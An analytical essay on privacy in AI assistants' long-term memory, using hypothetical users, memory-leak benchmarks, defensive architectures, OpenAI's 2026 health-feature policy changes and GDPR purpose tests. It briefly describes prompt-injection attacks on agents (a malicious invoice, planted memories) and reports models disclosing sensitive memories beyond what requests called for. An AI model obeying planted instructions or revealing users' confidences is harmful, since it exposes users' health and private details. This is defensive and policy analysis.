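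This approach was tested on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, using the PersistBench questions. On average, the best version reduced failures from unrelated memories by 8.8 percentage points, from a starting rate of 56.2 percent. The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories. Agreement with the user's beliefs hardly changed.

A stricter filter, which withheld any memory that wasn't similar enough to the question, cut the same failures to 24.4 percent. But it also raised the rate at which the models failed to make full use of helpful memories from 23.3 percent to 71.3 percent. An assistant with this filter might well miss the connection between sertraline and a cough medicine.

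Grouping memories by subject takes little effort and seems worth doing, but it would help Teresa only a little. Her allergy, infection, antidepressant and pregnancy would all appear under "health", and the model would still receive every memory whenever she asked for an email. The tests also used at most 16 memories at a time, far fewer than an assistant could build up over several years.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*, go further by keeping sensitive details away from the model until a task needs them. Their system, SP-Mem, checks each new memory for private information, such as an email address. It puts a vaguer version in the memory that the assistant searches and keeps the exact value in a separate protected store. For each request, the software checks whether the task needs a private value and, if so, asks the user's permission before retrieving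 only that value. Without permission, the model works from the vaguer version.

If SP-Mem classed drug names as private, the searchable memory might record only that Teresa takes a prescription medicine. The model could then write to her manager without seeing the word "sertraline". When she asked about the cough medicine, the software would prompt her for permission to look up the name of her prescription.

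Wang and colleagues tested SP-Mem on 5,400 requests from 100 invented users. When a request needed only ordinary preferences, such as the user's taste in food, SP-Mem exposed an exact private value in 0.33 percent of answers, compared with 16 percent when the model was given the user's whole history. When users refused permission, the rate was about 1 percent. SP-Mem almost never asked for permission needlessly, but depending on the model, it failed to ask in 8 to 16 percent of cases where it should have.

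These improvements are much larger than those from grouping, though the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted only exact values, so an answer that mentioned "your antidepressant" could pass their test, even though Teresa's manager would learn almost as much from that as from the drug's name. Invented users also state their details more clearly than real people do, so the software may be less reliable at recognizing private information in ordinary conversation.

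### Whose norms, and who applies them

Contextual integrity depends on norms that people already share. Patients, doctors and health departments have had generations to work out who may learn of a diagnosis, and legislatures have written many of the answers into law. ChatGPT's memory is less than three years old, and nobody has settled whether an assistant that helped a user with an infection in May should take it into account when the same user asks for dating advice in July.

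The tests of models partly avoid this problem. Mireshghallah and colleagues dropped every case in which their three imagined people disagreed, which left the easiest norms, and those norms came from GPT-5. When Tamber and colleagues asked real people whether a response leaked something, two people gave the same answer 78 percent of the time, compared with about half the time by chance. That agreement is reasonable, but it leaves many cases where a model would have no clear norm to follow.

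Defenders of the approach can reply that an assistant often doesn't need norms of its own. An email to a manager falls under the norms of employment, whoever drafts it. This reply covers three of Teresa's six tasks, those involving the manager, the anesthetist and the mutual friends. The norms are least certain in the other three, but there the information goes only to Teresa, who already knows it, so a mistake usually does less harm, although someone else might see her screen. The assistant can also say what it is relying on, for example "You told me in June that you take sertraline", so that she can correct it.

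A harder objection to answer is that the model has to judge correctly every time. Once a memory has been properly deleted, no later mistake can reveal it, whereas a memory left to the model's judgment is at risk in every new task. The model usually has to read the memory just to decide whether to use it.

The model's judgment can also change while the memories stay the same. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that further training for an innocent purpose, such as making a model more helpful, can make it worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones. Its example is a model that brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that updates its model could therefore weaken a user's privacy by accident.

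Defenders can point to how readily models follow instructions. When Xu, Yang and colleagues added one sentence telling the models to hold back, all four scored 0.3 or less out of 100. But none of those requests needed a sensitive memory, so a model could get a good score by ignoring every sensitive memory. In a smaller set of tests, where the user asked the assistant to draw on a sensitive fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond what the request called for in 17 of 40 cases.

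Instructions also had drawbacks in the tests where models needed some memories and had to leave out others. In CIMemories, stricter wording made GPT-5 leak less but also leave out more of what recipients needed. Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance from a longer instruction, refined by a computer search, that told the model to sort memories into directly relevant, relevant as background, and irrelevant. Training may help too. Tamber and colleagues used people's judgments to train a small open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, and its leak rate fell from 56 to 29 percent.

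The defenders' other reply is that fixed rules need judgment too. Software that applies the label "meals and medicine safety" has to decide whether a question about a hiking trip falls under it, and it will sometimes be wrong. This is true, and the working design already includes a necessity test before each use. But the design also deletes information, which limits the software's chances to make a mistake.

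The two approaches could work together because they reduce different terms in the formula for accumulated risk. Better judgment lowers *p*, the risk in each unsuitable message, and a retention period lowers *n*, the number of such messages written while the memory exists. With a risk of 2 percent per message, deleting a memory after ten unsuitable messages instead of 40 would cut the chance of a leak from 55 percent to 18 percent. Halving the risk per message as well would lower it to about 10 percent.

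## The case that an assistant is too unlike a health department

A deletion date and a better-trained model can each make a leak less likely. Daniel has a further protection because no single office handles his whole case. His record changes hands several times, and each time someone can hold it back, remove part of it or ask what it is for. Teresa lacks this protection because she told everything to one assistant.

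| Job | Daniel's HIV test | Teresa's chats |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the information | The clinic and the laboratory | ChatGPT, as it answers and asks questions |
| Recording it | Georgia's health department | ChatGPT, when it writes a memory |
| Interpreting it | Epidemiologists in Georgia and at CDC | ChatGPT, when it revises its picture of her |
| Acting on it | A local nurse | ChatGPT, in its next answer |

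Many of the surveillance rules apply at these handovers. If Georgia's software fails to remove Daniel's name from his record, for example, CDC staff can catch the mistake because they work for a different organization. ChatGPT also has separate parts, including a memory store, a search index and the model, but OpenAI runs all of them.

The contrast is slightly overstated. Georgia's staff read Daniel's medical records, infer how he was infected, store the answer and may telephone him, so one department can do most of the work. In a small county, one nurse might do nearly all of it. But the clinic and CDC are outside that department, and an assistant usually has no equivalent of either.

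### What changes when one system does everything

Someone has to read a fact before deciding whether to withhold it. When a tuberculosis program asks for a list of residents with HIV, an official reads the records, and the program sees only what the official releases. If Teresa asks an assistant to write an email to her manager, the same model usually decides whether to mention her sertraline and writes the email, so a fact it leaves out can still affect the wording.

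People also reveal more in a conversation than on a form. Daniel's form is long but finite, and CDC had to ask the White House budget office for permission to keep collecting the data. Nobody approves an assistant's questions in advance. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) cites research finding that people tell chatbots intimate things at least as readily as they tell other people, partly because they feel anonymous and expect less judgment. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website, argues that assistants encourage oversharing.

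Suppose ChatGPT had asked Teresa whether her partner had been treated, since that affects when sex is safe. She might reply that he hasn't been, that he doesn't know about the infection and that she caught it from someone else. ChatGPT needs only the first fact, but she has typed all three before any software can apply a minimum necessary rule. The rule can still limit what the assistant keeps.

OpenAI also decides what ChatGPT's memory is for, writes the terms that protect it and chooses the default settings, within any limits set by privacy law. Different public bodies make these decisions about Daniel's record. State law requires the report, CDC sets standards for protecting it, and an archives authority approves how long the state must keep it.

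According to Christakis, OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 for American adults on its free plan and its Go subscription. Personalized ads are on by default and, if memory is also on, draw on past chats and stored memories. Teresa's six messages were already in her account by then. Christakis also found that at two or more companies, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer can allow training on the whole conversation, even if the user has refused it.

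Locking a chat can hide it from a colleague who borrows the laptop, but may not hide it from the employer. In October 2026, OpenAI gave business and university customers locked chats, which users open with a PIN or their device's security check. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), a locked chat disappears from ordinary history and search but stays in the message logs available to the organization.

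Separating the jobs would still leave a health department and an assistant with different justifications for holding information. Georgia's register protects other people, but ChatGPT's memory serves Teresa and a business that wants her to keep using the product. The arguments for collecting information without consent and for keeping case reports permanently therefore don't apply to ChatGPT's memory.

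A company could reply that training on everyone's chats benefits everyone, the idea behind OpenAI's label "Improve the model for everyone". But under the WHO's guidelines, people are obliged to contribute only when surveillance needs complete data, and a company can train a model on chats from people who agree. The model might then work less well for people unlike the volunteers, which would be a real drawback but a much less serious one than missing a cluster of infections.

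OpenAI's safety summaries are a partial exception, because when they record a danger to other people, the company has a reason somewhat like Georgia's for keeping them. It has no such reason for remembering Teresa's pregnancy, so it should need her agreement to remember it, and she should be able to have it kept longer than a schedule would allow.

### Putting the handovers back

Much of this objection is about how companies have built assistants so far, and engineers can build them differently. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a research design, a small piece of trusted software that the model can't bypass checks information at four points:

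1. when it enters the model's context
2. when it leaves for storage
3. when it comes back from storage
4. when it leaves as an action, such as a payment

The check on returning information would help with derived records. Suppose an assistant had summarized Teresa's chat about gonorrhea and she later withdrew the chat. The summary would list the chat as its source, so the software would no longer load the summary.

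*ClawMMU* is mainly a defense against attacks, such as a malicious invoice that tricks an agent into paying it. But it shows that a single assistant can have internal checkpoints. How much these protect the user depends on what they check and who controls them.

### Memory on the user's device

If the memory exists only on Teresa's phone, the company can't train on it, use it to choose advertisements or lose it when someone breaks into its servers. Apple has come closest to this. In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant that can search a user's messages, emails and photos using an index that works entirely on the device. It planned to release a beta to users later in the year, though not in China or, at first, on iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

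The main drawback is that a phone can run only a fairly small model. iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini* reports that Apple's two on-device models have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The larger one needs 12 gigabytes of memory, so it runs only on recent and mostly expensive devices. The Next Web puts the model Apple uses in the cloud at 1.2 trillion parameters. Harder requests therefore have to leave the phone, and a question about how Ruth's seven medicines interact may well be one of them.

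Keeping information on the device also doesn't determine how long it lasts. The Tom's Guide article *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything* reports that the new app keeps conversations forever unless the user sets a limit of 30 days or one year. The conversations also sync between the user's devices through iCloud. Anyone who knows Teresa's passcode could read years of her conversations.

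There may also be other copies. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a February 2026 notice about the older Siri, the phone stored a history of the user's requests. Apple also kept transcripts for up to two years, under a random identifier that changed several times an hour. This is better than storing them under the user's name, but a transcript can still contain a name the user said aloud.

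### Processing the company can't read

Ordinary encryption protects a message traveling between two ends. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out that with a chatbot, the company is often one of those ends. Several companies have therefore begun processing requests in sealed hardware, an isolated zone inside a server that even their own administrators should be unable to read.

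Meta announced the best-known example, Incognito Chat, for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app in May 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) lists health first among the sensitive subjects people bring to AI. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe how it works:

1. The user's phone contacts Meta through another company, Fastly, which knows who is asking but can't read the request. Meta receives the request without the user's identity.
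2. The phone asks the sealed hardware to prove which program it is running. If that program doesn't match the version Meta has publicly logged, the phone sends nothing.
3. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that it shares only with the sealed hardware.
4. Inside the hardware, the software decrypts the question, the model answers it, and the software encrypts the answer and erases everything.

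Meta's staff can't read the chat, and the company can't use it for training or advertising, as long as the hardware, the program and the separation between Meta and Fastly all work as intended. Trail of Bits, a security company, found 28 problems in the underlying system, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed those eight before releasing it.

Outsiders need public logs to check the program. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that when the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of these logs in May, 30 had never moved past their initial state and the other ten had not been set up. This also raises questions about the outside checks at that time, but it isn't evidence that Meta could read anyone's chats.

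Incognito Chat gets its privacy partly by keeping nothing after the user leaves. That would have suited Teresa's question about gonorrhea almost perfectly, but Ruth would have to explain her kidney disease every time. Outsiders also can't easily scrutinize an AI system when even the company can't see what users asked, as eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* notes. If the model gave dangerous advice about painkillers, Meta might learn of it only if a user complained.

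An assistant can combine sealed hardware with memory. Confer, an assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the messaging app Signal, stores conversations encrypted with a key that stays on the user's devices, according to Briefly's *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*. Apple combines an index on the phone with sealed servers that discard each request after answering it. It extended this system to Google's data centers in 2026 and promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to publish the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.

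Axios reported in 2025 that long-term memory was one of the features that made full encryption of ChatGPT difficult. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in November of that year, OpenAI's long-term roadmap included encryption that would prevent even the company from accessing chats.

Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. It would bar the use of this information for training or advertising, limit how long it is kept, and keep any personalization inside the sealed system. Ruth's assistant could then remember information about her kidneys without making it available to the rest of the company. But sealing would limit the company's access, not the model's, so a model running on sealed hardware could still mention Teresa's sertraline in the email to her manager.

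### A gatekeeper between memory and model

A gatekeeper is separate software that reads the memory and passes on only what a task needs. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), an early version, the gatekeeper controls what reaches the model that talks to outsiders. If an outsider asks for more, the gatekeeper at most refers the request to the user. SP-Mem, which replaces private values with vaguer ones, works on a similar principle.

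*PerMIT* (2026) separates reading from acting more strictly. One model can read the whole memory store but has no tools, so it can't send an email or make a payment. The model that acts can read trusted memories directly. For anything else it receives an opaque handle, a placeholder whose contents it can't see until the user, another model or both approve their release.

The design is mainly meant to stop planted memories from controlling an agent, but a company could adapt it to protect confidences. When Teresa asked for the email, the reading model would find the mention of sertraline and the writing model would receive only a ticket. If she refused to release the drug's name, the email would have to say only that she had been sleeping badly. This answers the objection that a necessity test exposes the fact it is meant to protect, because the model that reads the fact can't send it to anyone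 outside.

Deciding each request as it comes up causes delays, interruptions and mistakes. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) criticizes the security or performance of gatekeepers that use a model to make each decision as the agent works. Asking the user avoids some errors, but someone who sees ten requests a day may start approving them without reading.

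Among consumer products, Apple's assistant comes closest to having a gatekeeper. Apple said in a September 2026 privacy notice that the software is designed to identify the data a model needs for a request, and that the phone handles many requests itself. But Apple writes both the gatekeeper and the assistant. Georgia's software for removing names does a similar job, but the CDC receives the data and can notice a mistake, while Apple's system has no equivalent outside check.

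### Memory the user holds

In March 2026, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud computing business held a workshop on giving users their own memory store, separate from any assistant. The workshop's report, *The Future of Personal AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), describes a store of readable entries, each with its date and source. When an assistant requests information, one component checks what the user has allowed it to see. A second component, the context router, selects the relevant entries and removes unrelated details. A log records each access.

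In the report's example, a boy called Ethan moves to another state, and his parent lets the new clinic see his vaccinations but not the rest of his health record. Teresa could similarly let a pharmacy's assistant see her allergy and sertraline, and a recipe app see only that she needed pregnancy-safe meals.

This comes closest to restoring the handovers, because the assistant has to request information from a store its maker doesn't control. It also makes changing assistants easier. If OpenAI introduced a use she disliked, she could withdraw its access and take her memories to another assistant.

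Earlier projects gave people personal data stores, sometimes called pods, but few people adopted them. The report attributes this to the difficulty of hosting a store oneself, a shortage of compatible services and poor support for setting permissions in ordinary language. It predicts that AI will help with setting permissions. But it acknowledges that most memory systems send information to an outside company's model to be filtered, so a user might have to disclose her whole medical history to one company to hide most of it from another. The report favors using a small model on the user's own device.

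Even a perfect router can't take back what it has released. Once a chatbot has received the word "sertraline", the word is subject to the retention rules of the company that runs the chatbot. So even when users hold their own memory, the companies that receive information from it need limits on what they use it for and how long they keep it.

The report presents an architecture and next steps, including open standards and trials in schools and clinics. It describes existing memory products as incompatible with one another. For now, users can only make cruder separations. Since October 2026, ChatGPT's phone apps have let people switch between two accounts, each with its own memory, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Teresa could use one account for health and the other for everything else, but OpenAI would hold both memories.

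### Doctors and information fiduciaries

Doctors and midwives also do all four jobs. Teresa's midwife asks about past infections, writes down the answer, decides what it means for the pregnancy and treats her. Medicine protects patients' privacy mainly through a duty of confidence. The midwife may use what she learns to care for Teresa, but generally may not reveal it without Teresa's agreement unless the law requires or permits it. This weakens the structural objection considerably, because it shows that combining the jobs doesn't by itself make privacy impossible.

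This duty suits conversation better than surveillance rules. The midwife can read the whole record and let Teresa talk freely, because the duty governs what she does with the information afterward. But it doesn't set an expiry date for each fact, and clinics often keep records for many years. It also relies on a trained person who could lose a license and who rarely has to write to the patient's landlord.

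An assistant doesn't take on a doctor's fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put another person's interests first, just because people use it like a doctor. The law professor Nita Farahany, quoted in TeachPrivacy's *Privacy + Security Blog*, said, "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn’t." In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks warns that "a doctor bot is not a doctor", since users may reasonably expect different things from each.

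In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposes a broader category, the information fiduciary. This is someone who takes on special duties about information because of a relationship with another person. barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020) reproduces the abstract of Balkin's later restatement, which would apply the idea to digital companies that collect and use people's data. These companies would owe duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, which would also bind anyone who later received the data.

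The table compares how the three models would handle some of the problems in Teresa's case.

| Problem | Surveillance rules | Doctor's duty of confidence | Information fiduciary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company wants to sell advertising aimed at pregnant users | A review decides, and could approve it | Not without the patient's consent | A likely breach of loyalty without her informed consent |
| The assistant recommends a sponsor's vitamins when she asks about meals | Allowed if it fits the stated purpose | Not a breach of confidence, though other medical duties may forbid it | A breach of loyalty if it puts the sponsor first |
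| The assistant stores Paul's cancer | The limits protect anyone in the records | Weak, because he isn't the patient | Balkin would protect anyone whose data the company collects |
| The stored pregnancy is out of date | A fixed date can end it | No fixed date | Care may require a correction, but sets no date |

The vitamin example shows a gap in purpose limitation. The assistant would be using information about the pregnancy for exactly what its label allows, "meals and medicine safety", while serving the sponsor instead of Teresa. Public health rules contain little about this problem because health departments don't usually earn commissions.

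Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that companies should use data from an AI agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use, such as advertising or training. They compare a company that breaks this rule to a lawyer who trades stocks on information from a client, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Their rule is stricter than CDC's standards, under which a review can approve a new purpose.

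But the proposal covers only agents acting with authority the user has delegated, and it would start with regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. It might cover an agent that rescheduled Teresa's appointment, but probably not the chat in which she asked about sex after gonorrhea.

Loyalty can also be hard to define. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) discusses whether it means obeying people or acting in their best interests. If Teresa told her assistant to forget the pregnancy, an obedient assistant would forget it, while one acting in her best interests might keep it in case she asked about painkillers. A retention schedule can also be wrong, but Teresa can read it to find out what will be kept.

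Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, argue that a company can't easily be loyal to users when it also owes duties to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users' data. Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that corporate law doesn't prevent legislatures from imposing duties to users. Tuch seems right about the law, since companies already have to obey rules that reduce their profits. But companies would still have a conflict of interest, which would tempt them to interpret their duties to users narrowly.

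Balkin's proposal influenced scholars but, as Marks notes, never took hold in law. Marks thinks it fits AI better than it fitted social media, because companies market assistants as advisers and companions and encourage users to rely on them. Marks also thinks American courts could recognize these duties now, and that companies shouldn't be able to disclaim them in their terms of service. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose them without new legislation. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would bar agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense.

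A duty of loyalty would also be hard to enforce. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users usually can't see a breach and that each user would lose only a little, so private lawsuits wouldn't be enough. Surveillance rules are easier to check. An auditor with access to the company's systems can find out whether a memory due for deletion in March still exists in April. It would be much harder to find out why the assistant recommended one brand of vitamins over another.

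## Whether a general assistant can have a fixed purpose

An auditor can check whether a company used its stored memories about Teresa outside their purpose only if somebody has first set that purpose. A statute can do this for a disease registry, so an official in Georgia who receives an odd request for the HIV registry can compare the request with the law that created the registry. ChatGPT has no purpose that narrow. It exists to help the user, which in one week may mean checking a medicine, planning dinners and writing to a landlord.

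A purpose as broad as "helping Teresa" still rules out some things, such as training a model for other people on her words or choosing advertisements for her. Because almost anything can count as help, this purpose is poor at keeping her tasks apart from one another, but it could still keep them apart from the company's own projects. In 2026, OpenAI tried to keep health information separate in both ways. It gave up the separation between tasks in July and part of the separation from its own uses in November.

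### OpenAI's health feature in 2026

ChatGPT Health opened on January 7 to a small group of users from a waiting list. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space with its own chats, files and memories. ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, to improve a health answer, but ordinary chats couldn't draw on anything from Health. If someone started a health conversation elsewhere, ChatGPT would suggest moving it to Health. OpenAI also required connected apps to collect "only the minimum data needed", which applies the minimum necessary rule to outside companies.

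OpenAI said on its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?* that it did not train its models on conversations in Health. It also ruled out using those conversations for advertising or showing advertisements in Health. Most of the page's answers about training were unconditional, but one included the words "by default", as did Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026).

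On July 23, OpenAI dropped the separation for new users, because more than 70 percent of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside the space. OpenAI gave the example of someone who wants recipes that take a food allergy into account, and called moving to a separate space "an unnecessary step". ChatGPT could now use connected records in any chat, and could use memories from health conversations to personalize any other conversation. People who had used the first version kept their old chats in a walled-off Health Project.

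Two rules partly replaced the wall. ChatGPT would ask before each use of connected records unless the user chose otherwise. OpenAI also promised not to use the records, or conversations that drew on them, to train its models or target advertisements, whatever training setting the user had chosen.

The permission prompts were the default for less than eight weeks. Since September 14, ChatGPT has applied the user's general plugin setting to new health connections, which normally lets it consult the records whenever they seem relevant. It still asks before a sensitive action, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on health data. OpenAI explained that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to skip the prompts. This figure counts users, unlike July's, which counted conversations. Most users evidently found the prompts unnecessary or annoying, but the new default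 also covers newcomers who might have wanted them.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, narrows the July promise about training, which was still on OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, in October. OpenAI still doesn't train its foundation models on data synced from medical records or health apps. But it may now use conversations that refer to that data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. In the notice, OpenAI explains the change only with the phrase "To help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant". According to Faisal's *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (2026), the change accompanied the feature's arrival on Android. Faisal still described the new rule as current on November 27.

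Suppose Teresa connects her medical records to ChatGPT and asks why she sleeps badly, and ChatGPT replies that she has been taking sertraline since 2019. OpenAI won't train on the prescription record, but it may train on the reply that repeats what the record contains. Because ChatGPT's training setting is on by default, a new user who changes nothing has agreed to let ChatGPT look up the prescription without asking and to let OpenAI then train on the conversation.

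| Question | January | July | Since November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chats can use connected records? | Those in Health | Any | Any |
| Does ChatGPT ask before each use? | No | Yes, by default | Not by default for new connections, except for sensitive actions |
| Can memories from health chats reach other chats? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can OpenAI train on the synced records? | No | No | No |
| Can it train on conversations that use them? | No | No, whatever the setting | Yes, unless the user has turned training off |
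| What does it exclude from ad targeting? | Everything in Health | The records and conversations that use them | The records; the notice no longer mentions the conversations |

The last row shows a gap in the wording, but OpenAI has not announced that it will use these conversations to target advertisements. OpenAI says it doesn't sell the data. Users can also turn off training, use a temporary chat or disconnect an account, and OpenAI deletes the synced data once the account is disconnected.

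The notice also describes a use that the July announcement didn't mention. ChatGPT may send "proactive updates" when a new record arrives or it detects a trend in the user's health data. These updates could help Ruth, whose kidney results need watching. But a service that once consulted her records to answer a question now also reads them when she hasn't asked anything, and both activities count as "helping the user".

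### Why the compartment failed

The sympathetic explanation is that health information also matters in conversations about other subjects. When Teresa asked for a week of dinners, the assistant needed to know she was pregnant. If she had mentioned the pregnancy only in the January version of Health, the assistant could have suggested unpasteurized cheese in an ordinary chat. A registry avoids this problem because nobody uses it for tasks like meal planning.

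The 70 percent figure supports this explanation, though less firmly than it first appears. The early users came from a waiting list, and OpenAI didn't report how often they accepted its suggestion to move a chat. Some may have preferred to keep their health chats with everything else. Others may have started typing in the box in front of them without thinking about the separate space. Both groups' conversations would have counted as taking place outside Health, but only the first group had rejected the protection.

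To produce the figure, OpenAI also had to identify health conversations in ordinary chats. It could have tried applying the January protections to those conversations wherever they took place. The figure doesn't rule out that this could have worked well, but it might not have, because mistakes matter less when counting conversations in bulk than when deciding how to treat each one.

A less sympathetic explanation is that a purpose set by company policy lasts only while it suits the company. Two days after the July launch, Startup Fortune warned that OpenAI could update the terms governing these records at any time, a warning repeated in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026). OpenAI changed the permission default in September and the training rule in November.

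The November change is the best evidence for this view, because the problem with the separate space can't explain it. Health comes up everywhere, which is a reason to let the assistant consider a user's allergy in a conversation about dinner, but not a reason to train on that conversation afterward. OpenAI could have kept its whole July promise about training and still let the assistant use the allergy.

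OpenAI has a respectable reason for wanting the conversations, since models that learn from real questions may give safer answers. The company has been sued over bad answers. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) mentions a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. But OpenAI could have asked users to volunteer their conversations, and it has not publicly explained why volunteers wouldn't be enough.

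Statutory purposes change too. American health departments used HIV reports mainly to count cases before many began using them to find patients who had dropped out of care. Statutory and company purposes differ mostly in who has to agree to a change. A legislature must vote to change a statute, and CDC has to invite public comment when it seeks to renew its HIV data collection. OpenAI promises in its notice to publish the new version and says it "may" give additional notice of a material change.

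American law does put some pressure on a company that changes its privacy promises. In 2004, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading program, alleging that it had revised its privacy policy and applied the new version to information collected under the old one. OpenAI's notice doesn't limit the new training rule to conversations that began after November 19. If OpenAI trained on a conversation from September, when it was promising not to, the FTC could make a similar complaint.

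Washington State's health data law could matter more, since it requires consent for a new purpose and defines consent as a clear affirmative act. OpenAI acknowledges in the notice that some of this information may fall under that law. Connecting a medical record is certainly an affirmative act, but leaving the training setting at OpenAI's default is harder to count as one.

### Europe's test for a new purpose

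The GDPR has a procedure for deciding when an organization may reuse data for a purpose it didn't originally state. The organization can skip the test if the person consents to the new purpose, or if EU or national law authorizes it to protect certain public interests, such as public security. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires it to consider at least five things:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
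- the context in which it collected the data, particularly its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, particularly whether they include sensitive kinds such as health data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The article gives these factors no weights and sets no passing score. The organization makes the first judgment, and a regulator or court can overrule it. Even with a favorable result, the organization still needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 to use health data. For a company like OpenAI, that usually means explicit consent.

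A company can try to avoid the test by listing many purposes at the start. In its April policy for South Korea, OpenAI (2026) lists preventing misuse and meeting legal obligations among its purposes, and says it may train its models on what users provide. Under such a policy, training isn't a new purpose. The GDPR guards against this mainly by requiring each purpose to be specific. In a 2013 opinion, Europe's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. "Helping the user" is presumably too vague as well.

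OpenAI doesn't offer its health feature in the European Union, so this application of the test is hypothetical. Suppose Teresa lives in Paris and uses an assistant with the July rules. She connects her records and asks whether sertraline explains her poor sleep. Two months later, the company wants to use that conversation for training, advertising and safety monitoring.

Training is somewhat connected to the original purpose, since a better model might answer her next question better, but most of the benefit would go to other people and to the company. The context counts heavily against training, because she asked her question under a promise that the company wouldn't train on it. The consequences are probably mild for most people, but a reviewer might read the conversation, or a model might repeat a detail from it. Removing one person's information from a trained model is also difficult.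 OpenAI says it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. This is a relevant safeguard, but a description of a rare illness can identify someone even without a name.

 The company would probably fail the test on the strength of its broken promise alone, and without that promise the answer would be closer.

Advertising fails more clearly. Selling a user's attention has almost no connection to explaining why she sleeps badly, even if the income pays for the free service. She may have told the assistant about the drug because she expected no one else to learn of it. An advertisement for a sleeping aid could reveal her problem to anyone who sees her screen, or reach her at four in the morning, when she is least able to resist it. Encryption would do little to prevent either. The company would need her explicit consent, which a line in its terms of service wouldn't provide.

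Safety monitoring has the best case of the three. A company can't responsibly run an assistant without checking for fraud, attacks and signs that a user is in danger, and most users would expect some checking. But a check might lead ChatGPT to suggest a crisis line, or it might lead the company to close an account or call the police. Under the test, monitoring is therefore easier to justify when the system is narrow, with short retention and few readers, like the one OpenAI describes for its safety summaries. The wording in the November notice is much harder to justify, because it goes well beyond purposes like preventing suicide and allows OpenAI to use health information to protect the "rights, privacy, safety, or property" of its users, itself and third parties.

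Article 9 makes even the narrow system hard to justify. Its exception for protecting someone's life applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, but a user who types about suicide can usually consent. A company would therefore need either the user's explicit consent in advance or a specific law to rely on. A health department normally has such a law, which is one reason its monitoring is easier to justify.

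### Advertising in chatbots

According to The Keyword, a marketing trade site, ChatGPT's personalized advertisements already draw on past chats and memories, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company doesn't share conversations with advertisers. The same article reports that OpenAI sends limited user identifiers to advertising partners and receives information about sales. Advertisers can still learn some of what a user discussed. If a company pays to reach pregnant users and a user clicks on its advertisement, the company can guess that she is pregnant without reading her conversations.

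Meta excludes health conversations from its ad targeting, which is a purpose limit based on topic. The exclusion applies across a general assistant, so Meta evidently thinks such a limit is possible. It protects Teresa only if Meta's software classifies her request for dinners suitable for week nine of a pregnancy as health rather than cooking.

Anthropic took a simpler position in February 2026, when it said it would keep Claude free of advertising. A ban on all advertising doesn't require anyone to decide which chats concern health, so it is easier to follow and for outsiders to check. But it is company policy, and Anthropic could change it.

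### Evidence that would settle the question

OpenAI's compartment was tied to one place in the app, and the compartment missed most health conversations. We can't infer from this how a compartment that followed the topic would perform. In that design, the software would recognize a health disclosure in any chat and apply the January limits to it and to every memory or summary made from it. Teresa could ask for dinner ideas in any chat, and the assistant would take the pregnancy into account. The company would keep that part of the chat out of training and advertising.

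A company could test this by assigning some users to the topic-based version and others to a separate space. It would need to measure how many disclosures each version protected, how often each restricted something harmless, and whether the answers got worse. It should also count how many people turned the protection off after using it for a few months, since someone who rejects the protection provides more information about it than someone who never noticed it.

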